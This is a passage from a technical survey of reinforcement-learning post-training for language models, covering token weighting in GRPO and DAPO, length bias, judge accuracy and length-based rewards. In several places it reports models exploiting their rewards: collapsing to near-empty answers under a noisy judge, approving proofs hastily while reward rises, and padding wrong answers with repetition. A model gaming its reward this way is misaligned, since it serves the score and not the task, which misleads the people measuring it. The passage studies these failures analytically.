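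Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, compared many more judges. They used GRPO, with no effective KL penalty, to train Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. A language model judged each response against a list of criteria, with points for good features and deductions for bad ones. The reward was based on the weighted total, so it was a score rather than a right-or-wrong mark. The researchers measured each judge's accuracy by how often it agreed with three much stronger models, which also marked the trained models at the end. The table shows four of the twelve judges, with scores on hard medical questions, where 1 is perfect.

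| Judge used in training | Accuracy | 8B score | 4B score | 1.7B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Gemma 4 26B got about a third of the criteria wrong as a judge, but models trained on its marks still improved greatly. Qwen3 8B was nearly as accurate, yet all three models trained on its marks ended up worse than before. So the number of errors alone does not determine the outcome. Errors that consistently favour one kind of response could do more harm than a larger number of random errors, but Plesner and colleagues did not establish why Qwen3 8B failed as a judge.

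The clearest collapse happened when the judge was LFM2 24B, whose judgements were little better than coin flips. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on them went from an average of 808 tokens per response at step 9 to about one token at step 49. With an accurate judge, empty answers would lose most of the reward, since the untrained model scored 0.29 on a mixed set of easy and hard medical questions. If the reward hardly depends on what a response contains, empty answers might lose nothing, and without a KL penalty nothing else keeps the model's text close to what it wrote before training. That would explain why the model could drift, but not why it drifted so quickly toward empty responses. Perhaps the judge favoured very short responses. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same judge and improved slightly on the hard questions, so bad rewards did not make collapse inevitable.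 The researchers did not repeat their runs under controlled conditions, so chance may account for part of the difference.

Purely random errors seem to do much less damage. Plesner and colleagues cite their earlier experiment on programming problems, where random error rates of up to 20% left the average score within about one point of a run with clean rewards. They also cite a report that Qwen2.5-Math models improved when rewards were completely random. In the simple model, a random reward makes $q$ equal to $p$ for every habit, so it should teach nothing. Later work attributes the improvement to a bias from clipping and to contamination, meaning that the models had already seen test problems. If clipping can improve a model when rewards are random, it might also damage one.

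### Rewarding the probability of the right answer

One way to take the luck out of a verdict is not to sample it. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, let the model write a trace $z$ for a prompt $x$ and then calculate how probable the known right answer $a^*$ is after that trace. One version of the reward is the probability itself, and the other is its logarithm:

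$$R_{\text{prob}} = \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z), \qquad R_{\text{log}} = \log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z).$$

If a malformed trace leaves a model checking a proof equally likely to answer "true" or "false", a binary reward gives it 1 or 0 at random, while the probability reward always gives it 0.5. The average is the same, so the comparison between $q$ and $p$ does not change, but a single trace can no longer get a higher reward through a lucky guess. A malformed trace that makes the model confident in the right verdict still gets nearly the full reward.

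The logarithm also changes the comparison, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An undecided trace scores $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. A checker that is right 72% of the time but always gives its verdict a probability of 99% would average −1.30, so an empty, undecided trace would score higher than real reasoning. If the checker learned to give its verdicts a probability of 72%, it would average −0.59, and reasoning would score higher again. The method also trains the answer probabilities directly, which should reduce overconfidence, but early in training, saying little could score better.

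Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not test two-way verdicts. On short mathematical answers, the log-probability reward worked about as well as a binary one when the model always chose its most likely next token. Llama-3.2-3B solved 43.3% of the MATH test problems with the log-probability reward and 42.7% with the binary reward. When the model sampled tokens at random, as it does in training, the binary reward did better, at 41.4% to 34.7%.

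The log-probability reward also shortened the traces at first. Their length recovered on problems with short answers but not on tasks that required a long proof, where Llama's traces shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, of which about 5 were formatting. The model did not become less accurate by the researchers' measure, and it predicted the reference proofs as well as a model trained to write them without any reasoning trace. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short traces preserved the reasoning but worsened the results. The reward favoured shorter traces from the start because they tended to have a higher probability for the right answer at that point.

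## How response length skews the updates

The simple model of malformed traces gave every response equal weight, but a response's influence on training also depends on its length. This matters in proof checking, where approving a proof can take a few lines and explaining what is wrong with one can take pages. *Proof-RM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the proof-checking paper, attributes a slow drift in its model's responses to uneven lengths and reports a "strong correlation" between sharply varying length and collapse. Several studies confirm that the weighting of long and short responses affects how a run develops, but the evidence that it causes collapse is much weaker.

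### Short approvals and long rejections

Yang and colleagues offer an intuitive reason for the difference in length. A model that finds nothing wrong with a proof has little to add, while one that rejects it may explain where the error is, why it matters and how to fix it. In their example of a flawed proof, the trained model's rejection is about twice as long as the untrained model's approval. The later version of the paper, *ProofVerifier*, also describes short acceptances early in training and longer rejections.

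A careful checker has to go through every step before it approves a proof, but it can reject one at the first serious error. A short approval therefore suggests that the model skipped steps or did the checking without writing it down. If the model is skipping steps, training that favours short responses could make it more likely to approve flawed proofs.

When a model solves mathematics problems, its wrong responses are often longer than its right ones. When it checks proofs, length instead correlates with its verdict, and whether that verdict is right depends on the proof. A long rejection earns the reward only if the proof is incorrect.

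### How much each token counts

The token weight is the factor by which each token counts in the update, before the advantage decides whether to make it more or less probable. For a group of $G$ responses, in which response $i$ has $L_i$ tokens, GRPO and DAPO use these weights:

$$w_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G\,L_i}, \qquad w_i^{\text{DAPO}} = \frac{1}{L_1 + \dots + L_G}$$

GRPO averages within each response first, so all responses have the same total weight. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group, so all tokens have the same weight and a long response has more in total. Yang and colleagues mix the two:

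$$w_i = \eta\,\frac{1}{G\,L_i} + (1-\eta)\,\frac{1}{L_1 + \dots + L_G}$$

They set $\eta$ to 0.6. Suppose a model gives two responses to a proof, an approval of 500 tokens and a rejection of 8,000.

| Weighting | Share of the approval | Share of the rejection | Weight of an approval token relative to a rejection token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50% | 50% | 16 |
| DAPO | 6% | 94% | 1 |
| Balanced, $\eta = 0.6$ | 32% | 68% | about 7.65 |

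One of the two verdicts must be wrong, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With DAPO's weights, almost all of the update goes to reinforcing the rejection if the proof is incorrect, or to suppressing it if the proof is correct. With GRPO's weights, the approval and the rejection contribute equally, but the rejection's share is spread over 16 times as many tokens.

If the 8,000-token response is wrong and mostly a loop, GRPO therefore penalizes each repeated phrase only slightly. In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues give this as a reason for weighting all tokens equally. They had noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, which GRPO's weights did little to discourage. But equal weights also reinforce a loop more strongly than GRPO's do when the looping response happens to be right.

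### The length bias in GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by length causes training to favor short responses among right answers and long responses among wrong ones. A short response gets a larger push per token when the advantage is positive, and a long response gets a smaller penalty per token when it is negative. In the example above, an advantage of −1 gives a 500-token response a penalty of 0.002 per token and an 8,000-token response only 0.000125, leaving aside the division by $G$.

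They call this a bias because the division has no place in the mathematics of maximising expected reward. For a reward $R$ and a baseline $B$, such as the group's mean reward, the direction of steepest improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\,(R-B)\right].$$

Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the next token leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Dividing by $L$, however, changes what training optimises. A response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so in the first update after sampling, GRPO effectively uses each response's advantage divided by its length as the reward.

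The preferences for short right responses and long wrong ones can cancel. The advantages within a group always add up to zero, so if length is unrelated to correctness, the two preferences should be equally strong on average. The bias appears when accuracy depends on length, as in the following example, which was worked out for this report and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose a model gives three kinds of response equally often, and half of all its responses are right.

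| Response | Tokens | Right | Average advantage | Advantage per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 500 | 30% | −0.4 | −0.80 |
| Normal solution | 2,000 | 85% | +0.7 | +0.35 |
| Long ramble | 8,000 | 35% | −0.3 | −0.04 |

Training makes a kind of response more common if its score is above the average. Without dividing by length, the average score is zero, and rambling responses become rarer. With the division, quick guesses lower the average to −0.16, so rambling responses score above it and become more common, although only 35% of them are right.

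Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides the summed token losses by a constant, such as the maximum length, and no longer divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation. The constant divisor gives every token in a group the same weight, as in DAPO. But DAPO divides by each group's total length, while Dr. GRPO gives a group of long responses more influence than a group of short ones.

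"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition mathematics with a binary correctness reward. Responses grew longer with both methods while the reward was rising. With GRPO, they kept growing after the improvement slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong responses on the test problems. The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because Dr. GRPO changes two things at once. It is also weak evidence about collapse, since the GRPO run became wordy without breaking down.

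The bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplified, and found that all five divided by response length even though PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text has the same fixed length. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the division increases the variance of the updates. Higher variance is a concern in a run that is already unstable.

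Experiments that separate right from wrong responses support part of this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method, and the one trained on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than the one trained only on right responses. However, the bias does not explain every difference between training on right responses and training on wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its comparison of the two with Liu and colleagues' correction, and the performance trends stayed the same.

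### What happened to the proof checker

Yang and colleagues trained their checker with all three kinds of token weight. With GRPO-style weights, its responses became much shorter late in training. It made hasty judgments, sometimes with no reasoning at all, but its reward kept rising, so the problem could be seen only by reading the responses. With DAPO-style weights, responses gradually lengthened, and the model became indecisive and reasoned in circles. The mixture kept the length steady in models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers plot length and reward but don't give the values in the text, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size.

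The GRPO-style run did not cause a lasting loss of accuracy. The checker's reward rose during training, whereas approving every proof would, by the earlier estimates, have left it below its starting level. The checker must therefore still have distinguished good proofs from bad ones fairly well, even with short responses. It may have checked the proofs without writing the checks down, or learned to recognise flawed proofs by their style. Accuracy on unfamiliar proofs would help to decide between these explanations, but the comparison covers only length and reward.

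Yang and colleagues attribute the two drifts to how much the model learns from responses of different lengths. With GRPO-style weights, it learns more per token from short responses, which are more often approvals, so it becomes more likely to approve. With DAPO-style weights, it learns more from long responses, so it becomes more likely to reject. This explanation leaves out the sign of the advantage. A larger update from a long rejection makes rejection more likely if the verdict was right, but less likely if it was wrong.

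Their own figures suggest that the two effects nearly cancel. By the earlier estimates, the untrained model is right on 91% of correct proofs and 44% of incorrect ones. If proofs within each kind are equally hard, rejections make up 9% of responses to correct proofs, with an advantage of about −3.2 each, and 44% of responses to incorrect proofs, with an advantage of about +1.1 each. Since two thirds of the training proofs are correct, penalties for rejecting contribute about −0.19 per response across the training set and rewards about +0.17. Giving long responses more weight should therefore make rejections slightly rarer at first, if it has any effect. This is a rough estimate, and the balance could shift during training, but a link between length and verdict is not enough to explain the drift.

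By contrast, Yu and colleagues found that GRPO's weights made responses longer and raised entropy when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Shorter and longer responses are both possible in principle. *Part I* (2025), a study of common training techniques, notes that GRPO's weights may favour brevity, because short right responses get larger updates, but also penalize long wrong responses too little.

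*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes that accuracy determines whether responses get shorter or longer. When most responses are right, the preference for short right ones outweighs the preference for long wrong ones, and length falls. When most are wrong, the reverse happens and length grows. This fits the two cases, since the untrained proof checker was right 71.6% of the time, while Yu and colleagues' model started near zero on the AIME problems. But in GRPO the positive and negative advantages in a group cancel at any accuracy, so accuracy alone should not determine which preference is stronger.

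Clipping might make the checker's responses shrink. The same paper describes the length bias as minor in GRPO, where right and wrong responses usually contribute about equally, and more pronounced in GSPO, the algorithm that Yang and colleagues started from. Because GSPO clips whole responses, it excludes a much larger share of tokens than GRPO does. If it excludes more wrong responses than right ones, the preference for short right answers would dominate, and the checker's responses would get shorter. Yang and colleagues could check this by counting how many right and wrong responses their clipping removed.

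### Tests on mathematics problems

The most direct comparison of weightings comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem, and changed only the weighting. The third method in their comparison, also called Balanced Aggregation, differs from Yang and colleagues' mixture. It averages over all tokens in the right responses, does the same for the wrong ones, and combines the two averages according to the number of responses in each set. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are right, the objective is

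$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k}{G}\,\mathcal{L}_+ + \frac{G-k}{G}\,\mathcal{L}_-\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_+$ is the average over tokens in right responses and $\mathcal{L}_-$ the average over tokens in wrong ones. Right and wrong responses then have balanced influence, as in GRPO, but a long right response still counts for more than a short right one. With only one right and one wrong response, as in the 500- and 8,000-token example, the result is the same as GRPO's.

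The table shows the average accuracy on six tests, in percent, at its peak and at the end of training.

| Model and training problems | GRPO-style weights | DAPO-style weights | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
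| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

Neither standard weighting was better in every case. DAPO-style weights reached a higher peak with the larger model, and GRPO-style weights ended higher with the smaller one. Accuracy fell from its peak in every run, and with the smaller model DAPO-style weights lost the most, about 5 points on each set of problems. Huang and colleagues call one of these declines a "severe collapse", but the model kept about nine tenths of its peak accuracy. Many of the other differences are about one point, and the table has no error ranges. The results are stronger evidence that weighting affects how well a model keeps its gains than that it causes the breakdowns described earlier.

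As further evidence of instability, Huang and colleagues show that with DAPO-style weights the training loss stayed well above zero, while it hovered around zero with the other two methods. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Before the model has changed, every probability ratio is 1, and the loss with DAPO-style weights is simply

$$-\frac{A_1L_1 + \dots + A_GL_G}{L_1 + \dots + L_G}.$$

If wrong responses are longer than right ones, this number is positive even in a healthy run. With GRPO-style weights, the lengths cancel and the advantages sum to zero. The curves therefore mostly reflect the difference in length.

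More usefully, they explain which weighting suits which model. DAPO-style weights should work better when lengths vary widely but right and wrong responses have similar average lengths, and GRPO-style weights when lengths vary little but wrong responses are consistently longer. Both models fit this pattern, though two are too few to establish a rule. Proof checking has both difficulties, because lengths vary widely and right and wrong verdicts on the same proof tend to differ in length. That may be why neither standard weighting worked well for the proof checker.

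Advice to engineers conflicts too. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends averaging within each response when length creeps up without any gain in accuracy. This is GRPO's weighting, which Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues blame for that same symptom. The guide says its advice removes the bias Dr. GRPO was designed to fix, but Liu and colleagues traced that bias to averaging within each response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) more cautiously says that averaging within responses can lead to overthinking or discourage approaches that need more text, depending on the direction of the bias. *λ-GRPO* (2025) treats the fixed weightings as rules of thumb and proposes letting the model learn its own token preferences.

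The gain in accuracy from changing the weights can also be small. When Yu and colleagues added equal token weights to their system, its score on the 2024 AIME problems rose only from 41 to 42. It then rose from 42 to 50 when they began discarding groups of answers that were all correct or all incorrect. They kept the equal weights because training became more stable and response length grew in a healthier way. They added their techniques one at a time, so the gain from equal weights might have been different in another order.

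### Whether length is a cause or a symptom

The first version of the proof-checking paper claims a strong correlation between varying length and collapse, but gives no correlation coefficient or count of the runs that did and did not collapse. The later version drops that phrase and says that when the model collapsed, accuracy suddenly fell while output length changed sharply. This describes what a collapse looks like, and if researchers recognise a collapse partly by a change in length, the two will correlate whatever the cause.

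"Varying length" can also mean either that responses to the same proof differ in length at one point in training or that the average length changes as training goes on. Token weights matter because lengths differ within a group, whereas the reported collapses involve a change over time. A run could have very uneven response lengths but a steady average throughout. Yang and colleagues do not report separate measurements of the two, so their results don't show which kind of variation came before a collapse.

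The order of events differs between runs. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run, length kept rising for about 15 steps after accuracy had dropped, so the loops caused much of that increase. In Yeo and colleagues' runs, length grew first, and accuracy fell once responses reached the length limit. Length was probably a direct cause there, since a response cut off before its answer cannot be correct. In other failing runs, responses got shorter, as with the coding agent that stopped working and the small model whose answers shrank to a single token.

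Repetition and the length skew could also reinforce each other, because a fault that changes a response's length also changes how strongly training responds to it. As a loop grows, GRPO-style weights reduce the penalty on each repeated token, while DAPO-style weights give the looping response a larger share of the update.

Yang and colleagues' comparison of token weights supports only part of such a chain. Changing the weights changed how length developed, so the weighting was a cause of the drift, but the comparison does not show that the drift caused the collapses. The drift was gradual, whereas the collapses came within 5 to 10 steps of the first odd traces, and the run with the shortest responses was still gaining reward. Yang and colleagues also used a language model to withhold the reward from malformed traces, and they credit this second remedy too with preventing collapse. They would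 need to repeat runs with each remedy alone and count the collapses to separate the two effects.

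## Experiments that put length into the reward

Changing the token weights alters how strongly a long response counts, but the reward still ignores length. Experiments that make the reward depend on length test the link between length and collapse more directly, and their results are mixed. A length limit stopped one model from producing loops and endless reasoning, but rewards for brevity made other models drop most of their reasoning, and one length reward encouraged repetition.

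### A length limit for an image judge

Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *MR. Judge*, trained a model to pick the best of two to four answers to a question about an image. They started from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads both images and text, and fine-tuned it on long reasoning traces from a text-only model. Then they used GRPO with five responses per question and the reward

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}},$$

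where $R_{\text{accuracy}}$ is 1 for the right choice and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response uses the required tags properly.

The fine-tuning made responses much longer, and reinforcement learning then brought only small gains. On validation questions, the accuracy reward kept rising, but the format reward levelled off or fell. Most of the responses that failed the format check contained repeated text or reasoning that was extremely long or never ended. Pi and colleagues therefore gave zero reward to any response above a maximum length, regardless of its choice. A limit of 1,024 tokens worked best, and both rewards then rose steadily.

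The task resembles proof checking, because a random guess among two to four options is right 25 to 50% of the time. The original formula could also reward malformed text, since a right choice with broken tags gets 0.9 while a well-formatted response with the wrong choice gets only 0.1. In a group with three well-formatted right responses, one well-formatted wrong response and one looping response that still states the right choice, the looping response gets an advantage of about +0.28. If it is longer than 1,024 tokens, the new rule changes that to −1.33. Yang and colleagues used a second model to screen the text for their proof checker, but the length limit removes false positive rewards from long malformed responses without one.

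Pi and colleagues explain the improvement differently. They think training tends to favour longer responses, which their model handles badly because it saw few long texts in pretraining. A length limit would help under either explanation. Their evidence that the limit helped is a pair of validation curves. Accuracy was already rising before they introduced it, so the limit repaired malformed text in a run that had not collapsed.

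### What to do with truncated responses

Most training runs already truncate responses at a length limit. In Yeo and colleagues' runs with a plain correctness reward, the share of responses over the limit rose and then levelled off below 100%. They concluded that the limit works as a length penalty. The penalty is crude because a truncated response may contain sound reasoning that needed more room. Some engineers therefore leave truncated responses out of the update, a practice called overlong filtering.

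Whether filtering helps seems to depend on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained models on mathematics and code with a limit that rose in stages. Filtering stabilized training at first, but in the last stage, at 32,000 tokens, penalizing truncated responses gave better results and shorter outputs. *Part I* likewise found that filtering helped at 8,000 tokens but led to longer responses at 20,000. This is probably because a tight limit cuts off much good reasoning, while most responses that reach a generous limit are unproductive.

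Filtering out truncated responses can also make truncation more common. In *EasyPPO* (2026), ordinary PPO training collapsed repeatedly. When the researchers dropped truncated responses from all updates, the reward among finished responses improved, but the share of truncated responses approached 100%. Training then maximised the reward among finished responses, regardless of how many finished. A model that finishes 5% of its responses and gets 90% of those right scores 0.9 on this measure, although it solves only 4.5% of the problems.

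Strict truncation has failed as well. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) tried to shorten reasoning by cutting responses off, even on problems the model had mastered. The updates became extremely large, entropy collapsed, and responses grew longer on average, with many containing a meaningless repeated pattern. The opposite happened to the image judge, possibly because Pi and colleagues withheld the reward from long responses, whereas this method also cut the text short.

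A tight limit also changes which problems a model learns from. *DLER* (2025) found that all 16 responses to many prompts earned zero, mainly because they were too long. The model learns nothing from such groups, so training shifts toward short, easy problems. *DLER* replaced uninformative groups, as DAPO does. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) warns that training under a short limit may shorten reasoning regardless of the length reward. An experiment that combines the two therefore doesn't show that the reward caused the whole change.

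### A reward that made repetition pay

Yeo and colleagues tried to control length with a reward that treats right and wrong answers differently. Short right answers earn more than long ones, to discourage wasted text. Short wrong answers cost more than long ones, to make the model think longer about problems it cannot yet solve. For a response of length $\ell$ below the limit $\ell_{\max}$, the reward is

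$$R(\ell) = r_L + \frac{r_0-r_L}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi \ell}{\ell_{\max}}\right).$$

The reward moves smoothly from $r_0$ for an empty response to $r_L$ at the length limit. The paper's printed formula swaps these two values, so the version here follows the paper's definitions. In the main experiments, as responses got longer, the reward fell from 2 to 1 for right answers and rose from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. Any response that reached the limit got −10.

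| Response length | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 tokens | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 tokens | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 tokens | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 14,336 tokens (the limit) | −10 | −10 |

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long traces from another model, then trained it with PPO. Length and training accuracy were much steadier than with the plain reward, and test scores improved. But with more training, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was exploring fewer approaches.

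The numbers in the reward make this outcome unsurprising. If extra length takes an amount $x$ off the reward for a right answer, it adds $10x$ to the reward for a wrong one. Suppose padding leaves the chance $p$ of a right answer unchanged. The expected reward then changes by

$$10x(1-p) - xp,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is below 10/11, or about 91%. On a problem that the model solves 30% of the time, padding a response from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens raises the expected reward by about 4.7. Yeo and colleagues did observe stronger pressure toward length when training accuracy was low. Repetition can therefore spread without any false positive rewards, because this reward favoured long text when the answer was wrong.

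To stop the repetition, they added a penalty on individual tokens:

$$r_t^{\text{rep}} = \begin{cases} -0.05 & \text{if token } t \text{ lies in a 40-token sequence that occurred earlier in the response,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They also limited how far back the blame could reach. PPO normally lets a reward affect all the tokens before it, but a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 weakens the effect with distance. With one factor for the cosine reward, $\gamma_c$, and another for repetition, $\gamma_p$, the advantage of token $t$ is

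$$A_t = \sum_{k\ge 0}\left(\gamma_c^{\,k}\,R_{t+k} + \gamma_p^{\,k}\,r^{\text{rep}}_{t+k}\right) - V_t.$$

Here $R_{t+k}$ is zero except at the end of the response, and $V_t$ is the second model's estimate of the rewards to come. Suppose a response contains 1,000 penalized tokens in a row. With $\gamma_p = 1$, the penalties add up to −50, and the full amount counts against every earlier token, including those in sound reasoning. With $\gamma_p = 0.99$, the first penalized token gets about −5, and a token 500 places before it gets only about −0.03.

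The penalty shortened the traces and improved test results. The next table compares discount factors, with accuracy in percent.

| $\gamma_c$ | $\gamma_p$ | MATH-500 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
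| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

A slight discount on the repetition penalty worked best on these three tests, but it beat no discount by only 0.3 to 2.3 points. Discounting the reward for correctness did more harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, reasoning that comes 1,000 tokens before the answer gets almost no credit, and the model learned to abandon approaches quickly and ended up performing worse than before training.

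Yeo and colleagues also tried a reward for right answers that rose from 0 to 10 with length, and responses grew explosively. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine reward and repetition penalty together raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.0% to 85.9%. Yeo and colleagues give no test scores for the same fine-tuned model with the plain reward, because that run collapsed.

### Penalties that shortened reasoning too far

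Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, wanted shorter responses from a model that already reasoned well. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on about 15,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem. Leaving aside a reward for correct formatting, the formula in the paper is

$$r = c + \alpha\,c\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right) - \beta\,(1-c)\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right),$$

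where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the length of the trace and $L$ is the limit of 8,192 tokens. The weight $\alpha$, fixed at 0.3, sets a bonus for short right answers. The weight $\beta$ controls the length term for wrong answers.

They count a run as collapsed when its average trace on MATH-500 falls below 500 tokens and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 consecutive steps. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy in percent, followed by the average number of tokens. These counts include both the trace and the final answer, so they can't be compared directly with the 500-token threshold.

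| Step | $\beta=0$, first run | $\beta=0$, second run | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 / 5,553 | 88.8 / 5,553 | 88.8 / 5,553 | 88.8 / 5,553 | 88.8 / 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6 / 4,678 | 87.8 / 2,778 | 87.8 / 2,879 | 88.0 / 3,366 | 86.8 / 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0 / 2,977 | 67.8 / 970 | 65.4 / 1,005 | 62.8 / 832 | 82.8 / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4 / 2,255 | 59.6 / 591 | 65.8 / 901 | 61.8 / 991 | 66.2 / 1,453 |

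All three runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. Of the two runs with a length term only for right answers, one kept 84.4% accuracy with 59% fewer tokens, but the other ended with the lowest accuracy of any run. Lee and colleagues conclude that leaving out the penalty on wrong answers is necessary for stability but not sufficient.

These five runs support that conclusion only weakly. If half of all runs collapse without the wrong-answer term, three collapses in a row would happen by chance one time in eight. The paper's wider comparison is more persuasive. All eight methods with a continuous length term for wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six others. However, these counts total 14, while the paper describes 11 configurations.

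Even the run that Lee and colleagues call stable did badly on harder problems. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 55.3% before training to 33.2%, close to the scores of the collapsed runs. A run rewarded for right answers without any length term still scored 88.8% on MATH-500 at step 1,000, and its responses had become 26% shorter. In this setup, the length terms caused the trouble, and the binary correctness reward was safe without them.

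### How normalization magnifies a small penalty

Lee and colleagues trace the collapses to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Their analysis treats a wrong answer's reward as $-\beta\ell$, so longer wrong answers cost more. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the gap between them largely sets the standard deviation, at about 0.4 to 0.5. The length penalty then exerts a small but constant pressure toward shorter responses. If every answer in the group is wrong, length alone separates the responses. For two wrong responses with $\ell_1 < \ell_2$, the advantage of the shorter one is

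$$A_1 = \frac{\beta(\ell_2-\ell_1)/2}{\beta(\ell_2-\ell_1)/2} = 1,$$

and the longer one gets −1. The weight cancels, so a penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.10.

They are also wrong to claim that the advantage grows without limit as the two lengths converge, because the top and bottom of the fraction shrink together. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. Normalization does, however, turn a trivial difference in reward into a full-sized update. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out the same effect for groups of eight. If one response has a slightly higher reward than seven equal ones, it gets +2.47 and the others get −0.35, as if it alone were right.

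Groups with no right answers are also rare. Lee and colleagues calculate that they make up 2.8% of groups on problems that the model solves 20% of the time, and almost none when it solves 70%. Groups with only right answers should be more common. If the model is as accurate on the training problems as on MATH-500, they make up at least 15% of groups, since $0.888^{16}$ is about 0.15. In these groups, rewards differ only by the bonus for short right answers, and normalization magnifies the differences in the same way. All five runs had this bonus. It could explain the collapse in the run without a wrong-answer term, and perhaps the other three collapses as well.

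A discrepancy in the paper makes this more plausible. The printed reward formula subtracts the full $\beta$ for an empty wrong answer and nothing for a wrong answer at the length limit, so it encourages longer wrong answers, whereas the analysis assumes the reverse. If the runs used the printed formula, the term blamed for the collapses actually counteracted them. The response lengths fit this reading, because they shrank more slowly when the term's weight was larger. At step 600, responses averaged 1,598 tokens with a weight of 0.01, 1,823 with 0.05 and 2,912 with 0.10. There was only one run per weight, so this could be chance. Another configuration did penalize length in both right and wrong answers, by subtracting $0.3\,\ell/L$ from every reward, and it fell to 68.0% accuracy with an average of 561 tokens.

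Lee and colleagues' own remedy, ACOER, gives a brevity bonus only to right answers. It measures length against a budget that follows the recent average length of right answers, and it reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. The model kept 88.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 62% fewer tokens. This was a single run, so it can't show that ACOER prevents the kind of collapse seen in one of two runs with the fixed bonus.

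Another option is to normalize rewards without dividing by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tried this with graded scores, and rewards rose faster and reached a higher peak. Dividing by the standard deviation can give scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 nearly the same advantages as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, even though the gaps are ten times smaller.

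### A bonus that removed reasoning altogether

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme shortening in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. They built a model of about 32 billion parameters for English and eight Indian languages, and in an unreleased branch they trained it on the preferences of another language model. This judge compared pairs of answers but never saw the reasoning traces, so their length drifted. The researchers tried three ways to control it, which they describe without formulas.

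They first rewarded the shortest trace. The average trace fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved. Next they set a target length with penalties on both sides. This still shortened the reasoning by 60% and cost more than 25 points on AIME. The design they kept has no effect below a generous budget and penalizes only traces that exceed it. A simple function of this shape is

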